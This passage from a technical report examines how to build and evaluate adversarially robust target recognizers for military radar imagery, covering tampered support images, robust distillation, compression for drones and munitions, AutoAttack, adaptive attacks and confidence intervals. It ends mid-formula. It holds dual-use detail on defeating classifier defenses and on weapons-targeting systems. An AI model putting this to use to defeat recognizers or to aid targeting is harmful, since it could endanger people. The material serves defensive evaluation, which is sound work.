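They report 78.0 percent accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks at a perturbation of 0.10 and 66.0 percent at 0.30. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.30 would be more than nine times the usual budget. But their network still scored 35.6 percent at 0.30 without adversarial training. In the 2019 experiments, PGD at only 8/255 reduced the accuracy of ordinary ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet networks to zero on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks. So their attack was probably much weaker, or their scale was different.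 They also report the same accuracy, 88.1 percent, without an attack and at a perturbation of 0.05.

The distance might be useful for vehicles, but a laboratory would have to test it with a strong attack first. The distance levels off near 1, so its gradient there is close to zero, and a gradient attack could miss harmful alterations.

### Altered support images

All the robust accuracies above assume that the support images are genuine. An opponent who can tamper with one of them doesn't have to attack the query images. If one image in a class of 300 has false features, the class average moves by 1/300 of the error in those features. The average moves by a fifth of the error in a class of five images, and by the whole error in a class of one.

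Planted decoys matter more here than with unlabeled images because the first images of a new launcher may well come from a parade or a site that the opponent controls. The opponent could also display a real launcher fitted with reflectors, then remove them before using it. Digital tampering is harder with images from the laboratory's own sensors, but images from partners or the internet could contain changes too small for an analyst to see.

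*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that limits the influence of false support images. It measures the distance from the query image to every support image of a class, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It also compares the query image with a text description of the class, which an opponent can't change by altering images.

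Suppose a query image of a launcher has distances of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 from the five launcher images. The ordinary average is 3.2. If an opponent replaces the closest image with one at a distance of 100, the average rises to 22.8, and almost any other class becomes a closer match. Discarding the smallest and largest distances gives an average of 3.33 before the change and 3.67 after it. Replacing any single image cannot move this trimmed average above 3.67 or below 2.67.

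Suppose the distances to five truck images are 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. Replacing one truck image can lower their trimmed average only to 5.67, which is still greater than 3.67. The answer therefore remains "launcher" even if the opponent replaces any one support image in each class.

On CIFAR-FS, with five classes and ten images per class, Lai and colleagues report 98 percent accuracy with unaltered support images. On Tiered-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, 92 percent of answers were correct and provably safe against any change to three support images. An earlier method that used no text reached 70 percent. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks on the query image, which robust accuracy usually measures. A recognizer may need both this defense and adversarial querying, and the combination would need its own test.

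Trimming can't protect a class with one or two images, because discarding one distance at each end leaves nothing to average. It may also work poorly for radar. If five radar images show a launcher from five directions, the query image may resemble only the one from the nearest direction. That image would have the smallest distance, so trimming would discard the most useful evidence.

With five images, a laboratory can at least investigate each one. It can record who took the image, where and when, and prefer images from separate sites and sensors. It can also leave out each image in turn and reclassify the query images. If the results depend heavily on one image, an analyst should inspect it closely, though the reason may simply be that no other image shows the target from the front.

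### Rare vehicles and unfamiliar base classes

Few-shot learning works best when the new class resembles the base classes. Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS each take their base and new classes from the same collection of photographs. A radar laboratory could use ATRNet-STAR's civilian vehicles as base classes, but these vehicles have no gun barrels or launch tubes. Adding MSTAR's military vehicles would help, although there are only ten.

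The photo datasets closest to this problem cover car models and aircraft types, whose classes differ in small details. Chen and colleagues tuned prompts on 16 photographs of each of about half the classes and tested on all of them. Robust accuracy on the classes used for tuning was at best about 10 percent for cars and 9 percent for aircraft, at 4/255. On the other classes, their own method reached about 7 percent for cars and 4 percent for aircraft. When they tuned it on ImageNet, which covers a thousand general classes, robust accuracy was 1.4 percent for cars and 1.1 percent for aircraft. Telling a T-62 from a T-72 is a similar task, so these figures are a better guide than the averages over all eleven datasets.

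Tuning on unsuitable base classes can even make a model less robust. On satellite photographs of different types of land, the untuned model had 22.4 percent robust accuracy on the unseen classes. Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning on the other classes reduced this to 5.3 percent, while ADAPT increased it from 22.4 to 26.6 percent.

All these robustness results come from photographs, so applying them to radar is an extrapolation. CLIP may have learned what a tank looks like in daylight, and some of that could carry over to drone or infrared images, but it probably learned little about radar images. If so, the phrase "a photo of a T-72" would add little information, and the text part of Lai and colleagues' defense would lose much of its value.

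A radar foundation model such as SARATR-X, pretrained on a large and mostly unlabeled collection of radar images, should be a better starting point. But good features are not necessarily robust, as the zeros for ordinary meta-learning show. A laboratory would probably have to train such a model adversarially on its base classes before adding a launcher. It should also check whether the pretraining images include its test vehicles, as they would if the model were pretrained on SAMPLE and tested on MSTAR.

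If the laboratory has a 3D model of the launcher, it can add simulated images to the support set to fill in the missing viewing directions. Without a model, averaging the few real views may work poorly, because the average of a front view and a side view may resemble neither. The laboratory should therefore also try comparing each query image with the nearest support image.

### A trial with the T-72 as the rare class

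MSTAR with vehicle variants allows a fairly realistic trial. The laboratory would treat the T-72 as the rare class and train on the other nine classes and ATRNet-STAR. It would draw 1, 5 or 20 support images from one T-72 and use images of the other two T-72s as queries. The recognizer should choose among all ten military classes, so that it can confuse a T-72 with vehicles it was trained on.

Robust pretraining with a new last layer is the simplest method to try first, followed by adversarial querying on the same base classes. The laboratory should test both against the same PGD attack. Repeating each test with 100 random draws of support images would show how much the results depend on which views are available. The laboratory should report the worst tenth of the draws as well as the average, because it can't control how a real launcher will be parked.

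The T-62 is the base class most like the T-72, so the laboratory should repeat the trial with the T-62 left out of base training. If robust accuracy on the T-72 falls sharply, the good result depended on having a similar tank among the base classes, and robust accuracy would probably be lower on a launcher unlike any of them.

The laboratory should also count how often the recognizer labels attacked images of other vehicles "T-72", since a recognizer that overuses that label would score well if tested only on T-72 images. If the recognizer does badly on either measure with five support images, it should not identify a rare vehicle without an analyst. It could still pass possible sightings to the analyst, and each confirmed sighting would add an image to the support set.

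## Fitting a robust recognizer onto small hardware

A drone, a guided munition or a small satellite has little power for computing and can't always send its images to a larger computer, so the recognizer often has to run on board. Suppose the detection stage passes on 100 candidate vehicles from one radar image. According to *ARMOR*, the adversarially trained network Attn-CNN takes 17.4 milliseconds per candidate on a small chip comparable to those that fly in space, or 1.7 seconds for all 100. A compressed version takes a third of a second for all 100. A vote among ten networks, such as the bagged models discussed earlier, would take ten times as long as running one of them.

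But adversarial training usually works better with large networks. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compares four networks, each trained 60 times on CIFAR-10 with six robust training methods. Even at their most robust epoch, all 60 copies of MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, failed on the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images. For WideResNet-34-10, which has about 20 times as many parameters, the number was 1,559.

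Network size may matter less on MSTAR. After adversarial training, the smallest of the three networks in *ARMOR*, a 1-megabyte design called Two-Stream, had 83.8 percent robust accuracy, while the 228-megabyte AlexNet had 75.4 percent. A laboratory should therefore try adversarial training on a network that already fits its hardware before compressing a larger one.

### Imitating a robust teacher

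In knowledge distillation, a small network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a large trained one (the teacher). The teacher gives a probability for every class, which contains more information than a label. An output of 70 percent T-72, 25 percent T-62 and 5 percent truck also indicates how alike the two tanks look.

A student trained only on unaltered images may inherit little of its teacher's robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled two robust teachers, about equal in robustness, into a MobileNetV2 this way. The student's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 38.2 percent with a ResNet18 teacher but only 5.5 percent with a WideResNet teacher.

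In their method, the student receives attacked images and learns to match the teacher's output on the unaltered ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(x)\,\|\,S^t_\theta(x+\delta)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(S^t_\theta(x),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $T^t$ and $S^t_\theta$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities after dividing their raw class scores by a temperature $t$, which evens the probabilities out. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. PGD computes $\delta$ to raise the student's loss on the true label. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between imitating the teacher and ordinary training. Goldblum and colleagues usually set it to 1, which removes the second term.

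One training step for an image of a T-72, with $\alpha=1$ and $t=1$, could go as follows:

1. The teacher classifies the unaltered image as 70 percent T-72, 25 percent T-62 and 5 percent truck.
2. PGD alters the image until the student's output is 30 percent T-72, 60 percent T-62 and 10 percent truck.
3. The divergence is $0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.6}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.1}$, or about 0.34.
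4. The gradient for each raw score is the student's probability minus the teacher's: −0.40 for T-72, +0.35 for T-62 and +0.05 for truck. The trainer adjusts $\theta$ to raise the first score and lower the other two.

If the scores moved by these amounts, the student's output would become 46, 44 and 10 percent, and the divergence would fall to 0.11. With an ordinary label, the gradient for T-72 would be −0.70, and training would keep pushing the student's probability for T-72 toward 100 percent.

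The MobileNetV2 reached 50.2 percent robust accuracy with the ResNet18 as its teacher and 50.4 percent with a WideResNet teacher trained by TRADES, compared with 46.9 percent for adversarial training without a teacher. It needs 1.4 percent as many multiplications per image as the WideResNet. Part of the gain may have come from reduced robust overfitting, because all the networks were trained for 200 epochs on the schedule that Rice and colleagues used when they found that problem. For a laboratory, the fair baseline is a small network that it trained adversarially and stopped early.

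### Later methods

A laboratory with several kinds of hardware would normally repeat the distillation for each one. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) instead train one large network and extract smaller ones from it without retraining. They first train the network at full size, then train versions that share its weights but have fewer channels and layers. For 50 devices, this took a sixtieth of the computation needed to distill a student for each. The extracted MobileNet was about as robust under PGD as one distilled separately (50.9 against 50.5 percent on CIFAR-10), though it had a quarter more parameters. A laboratory with only one type of drone has much less reason to use this method.

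*CIARD* (2025) trains a student network with two teachers, one accurate on unaltered images and one robust, and keeps training the robust teacher while the student learns. On CIFAR-10, its MobileNetV2 student had 89.5 percent standard accuracy, compared with 83.2 percent for RSLAD, an established method with a single robust teacher. But under PGD attacks, CIARD's accuracy was 47.7 percent and RSLAD's was 53.3 percent. The single teacher is the better choice for a recognizer that has to withstand deliberate attacks.

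In *CARD*, Li, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) add feedback from student to teacher. After one round of distillation, they use the student's outputs to refine the teacher, then continue training the student with the refined teacher. To avoid passing on the student's mistakes, they first alter each image slightly to make the student more likely to classify it correctly. They report higher robust accuracy in most of their tests on small photographs.

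### Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled public robust networks into a ResNet-18. A teacher with 73.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 44.1 percent, while a teacher with 56.9 percent produced one with 52.2 percent. The size gap between teacher and student doesn't fully explain this, because one very large teacher produced a student with 50.9 percent, while a much smaller and about equally robust teacher produced one with 41.1 percent.

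Lee and Chung trace the failures to attacks that don't transfer from the student to the teacher. They compute an alteration that fools the student and give the altered image to the teacher. They count the attack as transferring if the teacher's output is at least as close to its output under the worst attack on the teacher itself as to its output on the unaltered image. This happened for 98 percent of training images with the 56.9 percent teacher but only 20 percent with the 73.7 percent teacher. When an attack doesn't transfer, the teacher tends to remain almost certain of the correct class. Its output then hardly differs from an ordinary label, and the student overfits much as it would without a teacher.

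*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* further explains this harm. A large teacher can be confident about images that the student is too small to learn robustly, and the student can match that confidence only by memorizing noise. The paper proves this for a simplified student network that can't detect one of the two signals that identify a class. If the teacher is confident about training images with the undetectable signal, the student's robust error is close to one half or higher, even on new images with the signal it can detect. The error on those new images approaches zero if the teacher is instead unsure about the training images with the undetectable signal.

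The paper also gives a test for choosing a teacher. The laboratory first trains the small network adversarially, stops at its most robust epoch and lists the training images it misclassifies under attack. It then attacks each candidate teacher on those images and measures the average entropy of the outputs. For ten classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class gets all the probability, to 2.30, when all classes are equally likely. Higher entropy is better, but the teacher must also be accurate, since an untrained network would have high entropy too.

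Across five distillation methods, students of a teacher with an entropy of 0.06 averaged 42.5 percent accuracy under PGD at the end of training, while students of a teacher with an entropy of 1.88 averaged 55.0 percent. Accuracy had fallen 7.2 points from its peak in the first group and 0.5 points in the second, so early stopping would have closed about half the gap.

Lee and Chung's remedy weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version of that image. With the 73.7 percent teacher, this raised the student's AutoAttack accuracy from 44.9 to 50.3 percent. But a less confident teacher gave 52.6 percent without weighting, so choosing the teacher carefully is worth doing before adding weights.

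### Pruning and quantization on radar images

Pruning removes parts of a trained network, and quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits. *ARMOR* applies both to adversarially trained networks for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for each network.

It prunes whole channels, each of which holds the output of one learned filter. The next channel to remove is the one with the highest value of

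$$P=\frac{g}{S+c},$$

where $g$ is the predicted saving in time, memory or computation, $S$ estimates how much the network relies on the channel, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After each removal, a 20-step PGD attack measures robust accuracy on a small evaluation set. Pruning stops once robust accuracy has dropped by more than 5 percent of its starting value, which for AlexNet means falling below about 71.6 percent. The pruned network then gets ten more epochs of adversarial training before its weights go from 32 bits to 8.

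The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. FUSAR-Ship is a set of radar images of ships, with five classes and only 500 training images in this experiment.

| Network and image set | Size before → after | Original | Pruned | Pruned, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, MSTAR | 1.96 → 0.54 MB | 75.7% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| AlexNet, MSTAR | 228 → 12.5 MB | 75.4% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| Two-Stream, MSTAR | 1.01 → 0.18 MB | 83.8% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
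| Attn-CNN, FUSAR-Ship | 1.96 → 0.66 MB | 42.4% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| AlexNet, FUSAR-Ship | 228 → 17.9 MB | 39.0% | 38.9% | 39.0% |
| Two-Stream, FUSAR-Ship | 1.01 → 0.24 MB | 41.8% | 41.2% | 41.3% |

Compression made AlexNet 18 times smaller on MSTAR and lowered its robust accuracy by 2.3 points, a drop that may be hard to distinguish from chance on this test set. Standard accuracy changed by less than a point in all three MSTAR networks. Even after compression, AlexNet was much larger than Two-Stream and less robust, so the choice of network mattered more than how well it compressed.

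The ship results are less encouraging than the small drops suggest. Robust accuracy started near 40 percent, so it had little room to fall. The classes are also severely unbalanced, so a recognizer that usually picks the most common ship could score well above the 20 percent expected from guessing among five classes. Compression can't add the robustness that adversarial training failed to produce from 500 images.

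The benefits of pruning depend on the hardware. On a large FPGA, pruning the 8-bit AlexNet cut the time per image from 0.98 to 0.22 milliseconds and the energy from 25 to 6 millijoules. On a graphics processor, it barely changed the time. The small FPGA has about 4.75 megabytes of on-chip memory, so the compressed Attn-CNN fits, but the 12.5-megabyte AlexNet has to fetch weights from off-chip memory. More aggressive pruning cut Attn-CNN's time on this chip from 5.0 to 3.3 milliseconds but lowered its robust accuracy from 73.8 to 70.8 percent.

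All of *ARMOR*'s robust accuracies come from PGD, which can overstate robustness. Lee and Chung's best student on CIFAR-10 scored 57.3 percent under PGD but 52.7 percent under AutoAttack. Quantization could widen this gap. Rounding makes the output change in small jumps, so the gradients PGD follows may be zero or misleading. The 8-bit networks could therefore be less robust than the table suggests.

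### Distillation when images are scarce

*ARMOR* cites earlier radar work that combined pruning with ordinary distillation, but no published study appears to have distilled a robust network for radar or infrared targets. The results on photographs do not show how well the method works when both teacher and student are trained on only a few hundred images per class.

The first difficulty is that a teacher trained on the same 2,747 MSTAR images as the student may memorize them and become overconfident on them. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a teacher saved at its most robust epoch reduced the student's robust overfitting, while the same network saved at the end of training made it worse. A laboratory could also use the five networks from cross-validation as teachers, taking the output for each image from the network that didn't train on it, but this is untested.

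More varied images also help the student. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled a robust teacher using images without adversarial changes, adding random crops and flips raised the student's robust accuracy from 32.1 to 38.2 percent. Flips are less suitable for radar because of the shadows. Careful selection can partly make up for having fewer images. Lee and Chung trained a student on only the 4,839 CIFAR-10 images whose attacks transferred to the teacher, and it reached 44.0 percent AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 44.4 percent when trained on all 50,000. Standard accuracy fell from 84.3 to 80.7 percent. But this test used the unsuitable 73.7 percent teacher, and a better one might make more use of the other images.

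These images don't need labels, because RSLAD, which Mousavi and colleagues use in *ProARD*, replaces the true label with the teacher's output in both the attack and the training loss. A laboratory could therefore use filtered reconnaissance images, or simulated images of viewing angles that it never recorded. As with any pseudo-labels, it should first check a sample of the teacher's outputs.

Sometimes a partner can share a trained network but not the classified images it was trained on. Robust distillation normally requires both, according to *Out of Thin Air* (2023). *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) made artificial training images from the trained network itself, and student networks trained on them inherited significant robustness on digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10. *FERD* (2025) reports that the resulting robustness can be very uneven between classes, and makes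 more images for the weaker ones. With a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, this improved AutoAttack accuracy on the worst class by 6.4 percent. It is unknown whether images made this way would look enough like radar echoes to be useful.

A student doesn't necessarily inherit all of its teacher's weaknesses. When Goldblum and colleagues used non-robust teachers but trained the students on attacked images, the students still reached 43 to 45 percent robust accuracy. *CIARD* reports that MobileNetV2 students distilled with two single-teacher methods scored 63 and 64 percent against attacks computed on a robust teacher, while a MobileNetV2 trained adversarially without a teacher scored 65 percent. Distillation therefore seems to have made the students only slightly more vulnerable to these attacks.

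The teacher's mistakes on unaltered images are more likely to carry over to the student, because the student learns to reproduce them. If the teacher recognizes MSTAR vehicles partly by the grass, the student may too. To check, the laboratory can blank out the vehicle in each test image, as Shaya did, and see whether the student still predicts the right class.

### The order of work

The laboratory should fix its limits on memory, time and energy before training, then compress in this order:

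1. **Train a network that already fits.** Train it adversarially with early stopping and record its accuracy. If that is good enough, pruning and distillation may be unnecessary.
2. **Distill a larger robust network into it.** Choose the teacher with the entropy test, keep the best validation checkpoint and compare it with the network from step 1.
3. **Prune the better network.** Choose channels by their predicted saving on the actual chip, run a quick PGD check after each removal and finish with a few epochs of adversarial training.
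4. **Quantize to 8 bits.** If robust accuracy drops too far, keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision.

After each of these steps, the laboratory should measure standard and robust accuracy on the same validation images, both overall and for each class, because pruning could remove a channel that matters mainly for a rare launcher while barely changing overall accuracy.

The laboratory should test the quantized network with PGD, with altered images computed on the unquantized version, and with the Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as robustly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all three attacks.

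As a last check, the laboratory should run the same unaltered and attacked images on the chip and the workstation and compare the class scores. A large difference could come from the chip's arithmetic or a different brightness scale, and either could make robust accuracy on the chip differ from that measured on the workstation.

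## Measuring robust accuracy on a small test set

In *ARMOR*, pruning and quantization lowered one radar network's robust accuracy from 75.7 to 73.8 percent on MSTAR's 2,425 test images. If those images were independent, chance could shift each figure by about 1.7 points either way, but they show only ten vehicles, so the real uncertainty may be closer to 6 points. A stronger attack might also lower both figures by several points.

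Five kinds of error can affect a measurement like this.

| Source of error | Effect on robust accuracy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few test images | Too high or too low | More images |
| Related test images | Too high or too low, with error bars too narrow | More vehicles |
| Random training runs | Too high or too low | Several runs |
| Choosing the checkpoint on the test set | Too high | Separate validation images |
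| A weak attack | Too high | Stronger, more varied attacks |

### Why error bars miss a weak attack

Harmful alterations that an attack misses can only raise measured robust accuracy. A confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it estimates how much the score would change with other test images under the same attack. Testing on ten times as many images would narrow the interval but leave the score inflated.

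In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested 49 defended networks with AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

Networks that relied on adversarial training usually lost less. Carmon and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network lost 3.0 points, and Rice and colleagues' lost 4.6. *ARMOR*'s 75.7 percent comes from PGD alone. A similar loss would lower it to between 71 and 73 percent, which is below its entire 95 percent interval of 74.0 to 77.4.

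*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also warns that results depend heavily on attack settings and implementation. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) shows the same problem in radar experiments. It attacked eight networks trained on MSTAR, and on three of them PGD succeeded less often than the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On one of those three, FGSM fooled the network 65.4 percent of the time and PGD 60.3 percent. A well-tuned PGD attack should rarely do worse than a single-step attack, so a laboratory that used only this PGD attack would have overestimated that network's robustness.

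### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein trace many PGD failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss. Suppose a network gives an image raw scores of 1,000 for T-72, 700 for T-62 and 400 for truck. The computed probability of T-72 rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing every score by 100 would restore the gradient without changing the network's answers. In the most extreme case they report, a network's accuracy was 89.5 percent under an attack with the usual loss and zero under one with a different loss.

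The replacement loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_y$ is the raw score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals $-300/600=-0.5$, and it stays at $-0.5$ if the network divides or multiplies all its scores by the same number.

AutoAttack runs four searches on each image:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual loss takes 100 steps, starting with large ones and halving them when progress stalls.
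2. Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss aims at one wrong class at a time, up to nine in all. This covers every wrong answer in a ten-class problem.
3. FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer.
4. The Square Attack tries random changes and uses no gradients.

Different attacks succeed on different images, so an image counts as robustly classified only if all four searches fail. If one attack fools images 1 to 20 out of 100 and another fools images 11 to 30, each alone gives 80 percent robust accuracy, but together they give 70 percent.

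Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defended networks.

### Attacks designed for one recognizer

An adaptive attack exploits knowledge of a particular defense. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker should design it after the defense is complete and be restricted only by which alterations are permitted. The laboratory needs a new adaptive attack if it later changes the defense.

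If a recognizer thresholds each radar image before classifying it, almost every small change in brightness leaves the thresholded image the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD fails. An adaptive attacker can apply the real threshold when computing the network's answer but skip it when computing the gradient. This also works for 8-bit rounding. If the recognizer shifts images at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many shifts.

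In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defenses they studied, although nearly all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. The designers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense. The attacks that broke the defenses were usually simpler and targeted the whole system or its most important part.

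Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate this work. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that its best combination of AI agents broke 37 percent of real-world defenses. Agents have improved since, so a laboratory could let one try first, but a person should still try if the agent fails.

Some quick checks can show that an attack is too weak. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes a 2019 checklist that includes confirming that attacks have converged. For example, if doubling the number of PGD steps lowers robust accuracy by two points, the original attack was too short. A larger perturbation budget should never raise robust accuracy. At a budget of 128/255, the attacker can turn every image the same gray, so robust accuracy above the share of the most common class means the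 attack is failing.

### Three confidence intervals

Suppose a network withstands the attack on $k$ of $n$ images, so its measured robust accuracy is $\hat p=k/n$. For a 95 percent interval, $z=1.96$. The normal interval is

$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\pm\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

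The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, which solve

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom ni p_L^i(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom ni p_U^i(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

If the true robust accuracy were $p_L$, the measured score or a higher one would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were $p_U$, that score or a lower one would occur equally often. The lower limit is 0 when $k=0$, and the upper limit is 1 when $k=n$.

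| Correct under attack | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,836 of 2,425 | 74.0–77.4% | 74.0–77.4% | 74.0–77.4% |
| 183 of 242 | 70.2–81.0% | 69.8–80.6% | 69.7–80.9% |
| 9 of 10 | 71.4–108.6% | 59.6–98.2% | 55.5–99.7% |
| 50 of 50 | 100–100% | 92.9–100% | 92.9–100% |

All three agree on the full MSTAR test, where the margin is about 1.7 points. For an average MSTAR class, with about 242 test images, the margin is about 5.4 points. The normal interval is unreliable for very small samples. It can extend past 100 percent, and it has zero width when every answer is correct.

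The normal interval can be too narrow even when it looks reasonable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with true accuracies from 0 to 100 percent. With 100 test items, the normal 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Resampling individual items also gave intervals that were too narrow. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than necessary, but it guarantees at least 95 percent coverage, which suits a safety requirement, where overstating accuracy is worse than understating it.

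If a model has no failures on 50 images, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At a rate of 6 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be $0.94^{50}$, or 4.5 percent. (The table's upper limit is 7.1 percent because its intervals leave 2.5 percent on each side.) Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent takes about 300 independent images without a failure.

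### Ten vehicles instead of 2,425 images

All three formulas assume independent images, but if one T-72 is easy to disguise, most of its images will be easy to attack. Suppose the test set has $m$ images of each vehicle, and the outcomes for two images of the same vehicle have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the measured accuracy is then larger than the formulas assume by a factor called the design effect:

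$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Each image is correlated with the $m-1$ other images of the same vehicle, so even a small $\rho$ has a large effect when $m$ is large. With $m=242$ and $\rho=0.05$, the design effect is about 13. The 2,425 images then carry as much information as about 186 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.7 to about 6 percentage points.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective images | Margin at 75.7% |
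|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,425 | ±1.7 points |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 711 | ±3.2 points |
| 0.05 | 13 | 186 | ±6.2 points |
| 0.10 | 25 | 97 | ±8.6 points |
| 0.20 | 49 | 49 | ±12.0 points |

The value of 0.05 is an assumption. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points in robust accuracy across vehicles, since $\sqrt{0.05\times0.757\times0.243}=0.096$. That seems plausible because when Camus and colleagues trained on one vehicle and tested on others of its type, standard accuracy fell by 13 points for the BMP-2 and 22 for the T-72.

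Recording more views of the same vehicles helps very little. At $\rho=0.05$, images of ten vehicles can never be worth more than $10/0.05=200$ independent images, however many are recorded. Sixty vehicles with 38 images each would be worth 800 independent images and would reduce the margin to about 3 points, with fewer images in total than MSTAR's test set.

Simulation makes it practical to include many targets. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, simulated 1,000 radar images of each of 715 objects, all cylinders, cones and similar shapes. At the same $\rho$, their full set would be equivalent to about 14,000 independent images.

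Similar corrections matter in other fields. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analyzed a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, a design effect of about nine.

### Resampling by vehicle

When the test set has many vehicles per class, a laboratory can estimate the uncertainty without assuming a value for $\rho$:

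1. For each class, draw as many vehicles as the test set contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Take all the images of each vehicle drawn, including repeats.
3. Compute robust accuracy on these images.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of results.

With one vehicle per class, as on the standard MSTAR test, every draw returns the same ten vehicles, so the interval has zero width. If robust accuracy is 90 percent on the bulldozer and 60 percent on the T-72, bulldozers in general may be easier to recognize, or this particular T-72 may be unusual. One vehicle per class is too few to tell which. Drawing from all ten vehicles regardless of class would produce an interval, but some draws would leave out tanks, and the result would mix differences between classes with differences between vehicles.

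MSTAR with variants has three T-72s, which is only slightly better. Suppose their robust accuracies are 60, 70 and 80 percent. A standard interval for three measurements is 70 percent plus or minus 25 points. Resampling the three would give a narrower interval, from 60 to 80 percent, because no resample can include a vehicle with an accuracy outside the range already seen.

Bowyer and colleagues found that corrections for related items also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. A Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy worked well in their simulations, but its default settings would suit vehicles poorly because they make a correlation as low as 0.05 practically impossible. A laboratory should therefore allow for lower values.

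The right interval also depends on what the laboratory wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy on the wider population they represent. If the claim covers only the laboratory's 2,425 test images, and the network always gives the same answer to the same image, the measured accuracy has no sampling error. If the claim extends to new views of the same ten vehicles, the laboratory can calculate an interval by resampling blocks of neighboring views. To make a claim about other vehicles, it would need to test the network on vehicles beyond those ten.

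MSTAR's training and test images show the same vehicles, so even the 6-point margin doesn't cover the difference in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar ones. Random splits make this worse by placing similar views in both sets. *SRAW-Attack* uses a random three quarters of MSTAR for training. If each vehicle's views form a ring, about 94 percent of test images have an immediate neighbor in the training set. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) took both its training and test images from simulated vehicles seen at 1-degree intervals, and its network reached 100 percent standard accuracy.

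### Random training runs

Training the same network from different random starting weights gives somewhat different robust accuracies. This variation affects any claim that one training method is better than another, but not the score of a single finished network.

Suppose five runs score 73, 74, 75, 76 and 78 percent. Their average is 75.2 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Reporting only the best run would overstate the method's average by nearly 3 points. More test images wouldn't reduce the variation between runs.

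Goodwin and colleagues trained and tested each method four times on different parts of their data. They measured robustness by the size of the smallest harmful alteration they found, relative to the image. The score was 0.0201 ± 0.0011 for the basic network and 0.0224 ± 0.0026 for the method they ranked highest. The gap of 0.0023 is smaller than the ± 0.0026 on the higher score, so the ranking could easily change with more runs.

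### Comparing two networks on the same images

The intervals for *ARMOR*'s two figures, 75.7 and 73.8 percent, overlap. A test that treats the figures as coming from separate sets of images gives a p-value of 0.12, meaning that two equally robust networks would differ by at least this much 12 percent of the time. Both networks were tested on the same images, so a paired test can be much more sensitive.

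McNemar's test ignores the images that both networks get right or both get wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the first network classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only the second does. If the networks are equally robust, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The test computes

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

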